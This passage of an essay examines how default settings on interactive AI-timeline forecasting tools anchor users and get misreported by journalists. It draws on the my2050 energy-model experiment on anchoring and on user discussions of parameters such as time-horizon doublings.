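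| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, as the newspapers compared it | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The AI Futures Project accepts part of the blame for this second mistake because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It had tried to prevent the confusion, though, by adding a note near the top of *AI 2027* in November 2025 saying that 2027 was the most likely year and that the medians were somewhat later. The Guardian told readers that 2027 was a "most likely" guess but still presented it alongside 2034.

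The error stayed in news coverage after the page was corrected. The project wrote to the contact address of each publication, but only one replied, and it denied that its article contained a mistake. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, still gave 2034 as Kokotajlo's median for AGI. That date was originally another forecaster's, and it was for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been about mid-2029 since April, when Kokotajlo and colleagues brought their forecasts forward.

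Some readers of the project's own announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), made the same mistake as journalists. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader praised the honesty of moving the median for AC from 2027 to 2031, and Kokotajlo replied that for him the shift was "more like from 2027 to 2029". Another reader treated the four-year delay as the main result and said it had reduced their trust in the forecasters. This reader counted from 2023, when the current period of AI began, so the delay doubled the wait. The announcement has separate sections for Lifland's and Kokotajlo's views, and readers who reached them would have seen Kokotajlo's date of 2030.

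A default therefore works as a published forecast, and readers attribute it to whoever they associate with the page. The option to adjust the date makes no difference to readers who leave the settings alone. A label helps only those who read it, and the date appears in headlines without it.

Switching the defaults to Kokotajlo's inputs meant that readers who assumed the forecast was his were now right. But they could still mistake one person's inputs for the view of a group whose members disagree, or a conditional forecast for an all-things-considered one. Showing two named curves when the page opens would help more, because a journalist would then have to choose one or report both.

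### What starting positions did to users of my2050

People who do move the controls may still end up close to where they began. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. Someone judging an unfamiliar quantity starts from whatever number is at hand and adjusts it too little. *Effects of exemplar scenarios on public preferences for energy futures* (Demski, Spence and Pidgeon, 2017) tested for anchoring on my2050, an interactive model of the British energy system that the UK government launched in 2011.

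Users of my2050 design an energy system for 2050 by setting seven levers for supply, such as nuclear power and offshore wind, and seven for demand, such as home insulation and travel. Each lever has four positions, from 0 (no effort) to 3 (the greatest effort). Users have to cut carbon emissions to 20% of the 1990 level before they can submit a design.

The polling company Ipsos MORI ran the experiment online in August 2012, with quotas to make the participants broadly representative of British adults. It assigned them at random to three versions of the tool:

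- 1,800 people started with every lever at 0.
- 204 people started from a "high-technology" design that already met the target, mainly through nuclear power, biofuels, and carbon capture (trapping the carbon dioxide from power stations that burn coal and gas).
- 210 people started from a "low-carbon living" design that also met the target, mainly through renewable energy and lower demand.

The instructions asked the two smaller groups to explore the ready-made future and change it to create their own. Nobody saw the names of the designs.

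The starting design affected almost every lever. Of those who began with carbon capture at its highest position, 44% left it there. Of those who began with it at 0 in the low-carbon design, 12% raised it to the highest position. With samples of this size, the margin of error on that difference of 32 points is about 8 points. (The overall test statistic in the paper, an F of 4,396, must be a misprint, but the percentages leave no doubt about the effect.)

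The arrows in this table show how far people moved each lever, from its starting position to the average final choice. The averages come from the percentages that Demski and colleagues published.

| Lever | High-technology start | Low-carbon start | Every lever at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | 3 → 2.1 | 0 → 1.1 | 0 → 1.6 |
| Nuclear power | 3 → 1.6 | 0 → 0.8 | 0 → 1.2 |
| Biofuels | 3 → 2.3 | 1 → 1.4 | 0 → 1.9 |
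| Offshore wind | 0 → 1.9 | 3 → 2.5 | 0 → 2.1 |
| Home efficiency | 1 → 2.0 | 3 → 2.7 | 0 → 2.3 |
| Heating fuel | 1 → 1.6 | 2 → 2.3 | 0 → 1.9 |
| Cuts in manufacturing | 1 → 1.1 | 1 → 1.2 | 0 → 1.1 |

People moved well away from their starting positions. Those who started without any offshore wind, for example, added a lot of it. But part of the difference between the starting positions nearly always remained. For carbon capture, the two designs began three steps apart and people's choices ended one step apart, so a third of the gap remained. A quarter of the gap remained for nuclear power, and about a fifth for offshore wind.

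Demski and colleagues conclude that anchoring is strongest where people have weak or mixed opinions, as with carbon capture, and weakest where they have firm ones, as with renewable energy. The averages only partly support this. Home efficiency was the most popular option in the group that started from zero, yet a third of the gap remained for that option too. For heating fuel, where the designs began one step apart, about 70% of the gap remained.

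One reason may be that people respond to the whole design as well as to each lever. Carbon capture started at 0 in both the low-carbon design and the version with everything at 0, but people chose an average of 1.1 when they started from the first and 1.6 when they started from the second. The low-carbon design already met the target, so people who started there didn't need to add carbon capture, while those who started with everything at 0 still had to cut emissions. Some of what looks like anchoring is therefore people stopping once they had a design that worked.

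People spent an average of roughly 9 to 12.5 minutes on the task, depending on the version, and those who started from zero took longest, which fits either explanation. Yet all three groups were about equally satisfied with the future they had made, on average calling themselves "fairly happy" with it. So asking users whether the result reflects their views won't reveal that the starting position influenced it.

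As a remedy, Demski and colleagues propose showing people several contrasting examples. Choices that stay the same whichever example comes first are probably real preferences. A visitor to an AI playground can do this alone by loading a preset with an early forecast, adjusting it until it looks right, and then doing the same with a late one. If the two results are years apart, the visitor doesn't yet have a forecast of their own.

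Chatterton (2017), in *Public engagement*, a commentary on the experiment, warns that subtler features of a tool may also steer people, such as which options it offers and how it describes them. The documents that accompany the tool call the greatest efforts "heroic", which does little to encourage people to choose them. A cautious visitor to takeoffspeeds.com may likewise prefer the "conservative" values because of their name, though in forecasting a conservative value is no more likely to be right. Davidson's conservative values have so far matched events less well than the "aggressive" ones.

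### Does using a tool change people's minds?

Participants in the my2050 experiment also answered questions about energy before and after using the tool. Afterwards they were slightly more willing to reduce their own energy use, slightly more favourable to renewable energy and slightly less favourable to fossil fuels. Their concern about climate change hardly changed (2.89 before and 2.90 after, on a four-point scale), and neither did their concern about energy security (3.17 before and 3.15 after).

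Demski and colleagues take this to mean that the tool strengthened preferences people already had. If they are right, interactive models may be less likely to make people reconsider than some hope. But the experiment can't establish that the tool had this effect, for two reasons.

One limitation is that the experiment had no control group. Everybody used some version of the tool, so the random assignment shows the effect of different starting positions but not the effect of using the tool. People had just completed a long questionnaire about energy, which alone could have shifted their later answers. A control group would have answered the same questions twice with an unrelated task in between. To separate the effect of interaction from the effect of information, the experiment would also have needed a group that read about the same energy options without any levers to move.

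Average opinion can also shift in a popular direction without anybody's existing view hardening. Most participants liked renewable energy to begin with, so the average would rise if my2050 made everyone like it a little more, just as it would if each person became more convinced of what they already thought. Participants who began by disliking renewables can show which happened, because they would dislike them more afterwards if the tool strengthens existing views and less if it persuades. Persuasion is quite plausible, because participants can't finish without cutting emissions by 80%.

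The starting design had a large effect on where people set the levers but no detectable effect on these changes in attitude. People may have treated their final design as an answer to a puzzle and kept their general opinions separate. That would be reassuring for AI playgrounds, since it would mean that visitors can keep a default setting without adopting it as their own view. But with only about 200 people in each of the two smaller groups, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

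The results also depend on who uses the tool. *Carbon reduction scenarios for 2050* (Allen and Chatterton, 2013) analysed the choices of 10,983 people who had found my2050 on their own. These volunteers preferred reducing demand to changing supply, but the representative sample showed no such preference. The difference is probably because people who seek out a carbon calculator are more willing than most to change how they live. Although the volunteers outnumbered the representative sample about five to one, their choices were a less accurate guide to public opinion.

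Visitors to AI playgrounds also choose to be there. An investor who admired the AI Futures Project's work told its forecasters that well-educated friends gave up on it almost immediately because of the acronyms and unfamiliar terms. Those who stay long enough to adjust 33 parameters must be unusually interested in the subject, and many will have arrived with a date in mind. If the project published the average of its visitors' settings, it would describe only this group.

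### What users of the AI playgrounds report

Users of the AI playgrounds have described their experiences in reviews and blog comments. These accounts show some of the ways people use the tools, but not how common any experience is.

The most favourable report comes from one of the reviewers of Davidson's work. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer recalls being "fairly confused" by the abstract and short summary until trying the playground and reading the long summary. Because the reviewer did both, the improvement can't be attributed to the playground alone. The reviewer still asked Davidson to link to the playground early and prominently, and to present the results as the model's conclusions for certain inputs, not as the conclusions of an "analysis".

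The reviewer understood the model but still disagreed with its defaults. The reviewer expected takeoff to come sooner and go faster, because a new technique might suddenly carry AI "over the finish line", and the model can't represent such a jump. The reviewer's example was chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. If a model like Davidson's did apply, the reviewer expected a *slower* takeoff than its default, because the FLOP gap was probably wider than Davidson assumed. Ideally, a playground leaves readers able to say, as this reviewer could, which input they dispute and which of their beliefs no input can express. The reviewer's response also fits the my2050 finding that people with firm opinions are harder to anchor, though one expert is weak evidence.

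The reviewer also objected that Davidson's model, at the time, left out by default the option of making up for less training by letting AI think for longer. The reviewer rated this a serious problem because the results were very sensitive to the option and developers would surely use it. Few visitors would notice such a default, since they might question a number on a slider but would tend to assume that a missing feature was part of the model's design.

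Defaults can mislead analysts as well. Davidson's ranking of inputs could change under different defaults. The reviewer asked for the effect of each input averaged over many values of the others, and for the effect of each pair of inputs together. Without these results, someone who rejects the defaults can't be sure that the top-ranked inputs are the ones that matter for their own forecast.

Other users compare parameters to find out why they disagree with somebody. When a commenter on the April 2026 update gave a date for the full automation of AI research, another asked for the commenter's median value for every adjustable parameter in the model. A third pointed out that if the time horizon doubled every 125 days, AI would reach one-month tasks only about six months earlier than the commenter had previously forecast, yet the commenter's date for full automation had moved two years earlier.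 The third person asked whether the rest of the change came from expecting a quicker step from one-month tasks to full automation or even faster doublings. The commenter replied that they now expected faster progress in general, more acceleration from AI itself, and doublings that start getting easier sooner.

That conversation went well because the participants had a shared set of parameters to ask about. It also showed how unsettled an informed person's numbers can be. The commenter first claimed a position between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then decided after a closer look that it was close to Lifland's, and remarked that these views weren't very stable on reflection. If careful forecasters change their views this much, a casual visitor's opinion about how fast AI's research taste improves must be very easy to anchor.

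Discussing one parameter in words can also make a disagreement look bigger than it is. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a physicist named the shrinking time horizon doublings as their biggest disagreement with the default assumptions. The project had argued that the time horizon must eventually reach infinity, and the physicist replied that an infinite horizon is unnecessary. They reasoned that a programmer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming does ten years of it in total, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks already exceeds any human. The physicist thought one month might be enough in practice.

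The two sides went on to argue about how human and AI performance improve with extra time, and neither gave way. But they could have compared dates. The simplified calculation that gives 42 months with Kokotajlo's three-year requirement also works for the physicist's numbers:

| Doublings | Time horizon needed | Months until AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Each 10% shorter than the last | 3 years (Kokotajlo, December 2025) | 42 |
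| All equal | 10 years | 84 |
| All equal | 1 month | 46 |

If one month is enough, the physicist's view gives nearly the same date as Kokotajlo's, because the physicist rejects one default that makes AC arrive early and another that makes it arrive late, and the two objections almost cancel out. Changing only the doublings would have suggested a gap of 33 months. Someone who entered both beliefs on the page would have seen that the argument made little difference to the forecast.

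Some people who praise adjustable assumptions seem not to adjust them. A physician compared the model to the prognostic models that doctors use, which support a decision without dictating it, and called its transparency "the feature". The physician then asked which parameters had the most influence, and a developer pointed to the five main sliders. The physician may well have read only the announcement, and have trusted the forecasts more because other people could check them. That is reasonable up to a point, since others did check them, but it means that controls can make a default more credible even to people who never use them.

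Readers who felt overwhelmed by the number of parameters are also likely to leave most of them unchanged. But a few commenters checked the page closely. One noticed that it gave Lifland's time horizon requirement as 130 years when the documentation said 125, which turned out to be a rounding error in the web page.

### How far the energy evidence carries over

The my2050 instructions asked people to create a future they would like to live in, within realistic limits, whereas users of an AI playground estimate what will happen. Someone who leaves nuclear power near an arbitrary starting position in my2050 has let chance decide a question about their own preferences. Leaving an AI parameter near its default can be more reasonable, because the user may be deferring sensibly to a forecaster who has spent months on it. The deference becomes a mistake if the user forgets about it and counts the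 resulting date as a second, independent opinion.

The starting position influenced how many wind turbines people wanted, even though most people have heard of turbines and have some opinion about them. Very few people have an opinion about how quickly research ideas become harder to find, which suggests that anchoring is stronger on AI playgrounds.

Visitors to aifuturesmodel.com are under less pressure to engage than the participants in the experiment were, however. The participants belonged to a survey panel, earned points for taking part and had to submit a design to continue. Visitors to the site don't have to submit anything, and they see a finished forecast before they do anything. A much larger share of them probably leave every setting unchanged, and for those people the default has its full effect.

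The three-input uplift model shows roughly how large these effects could be. Suppose half of its visitors see a default doubling time of 3.5 months and the other half see 5 months, with Kokotajlo's values for the other inputs. Visitors who change nothing will get dates six months apart. If visitors who adjust the doubling time keep a third of the gap, as my2050 users did with carbon capture, their dates will be only about two months apart. Anchoring on several inputs could have a larger effect, especially if the defaults all shift the date in the same direction. Even so, builders who worry about defaults should probably think first about the visitors who never change them.

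The AI Futures Project could easily measure both effects. It could show Lifland's defaults to half of its visitors and Kokotajlo's to the other half, and compare the settings they end with. The January 2026 change of default was a rough version of this experiment. If the page's server kept records from that month, the project could check whether visitors' final settings moved when the default did. The comparison would be imperfect, because the people who came after the newspaper articles may have differed from those who came before. A proper trial would also ask visitors for their own predicted date before the page loads and again a week later, to test whether their views had changed or they had only moved the sliders.
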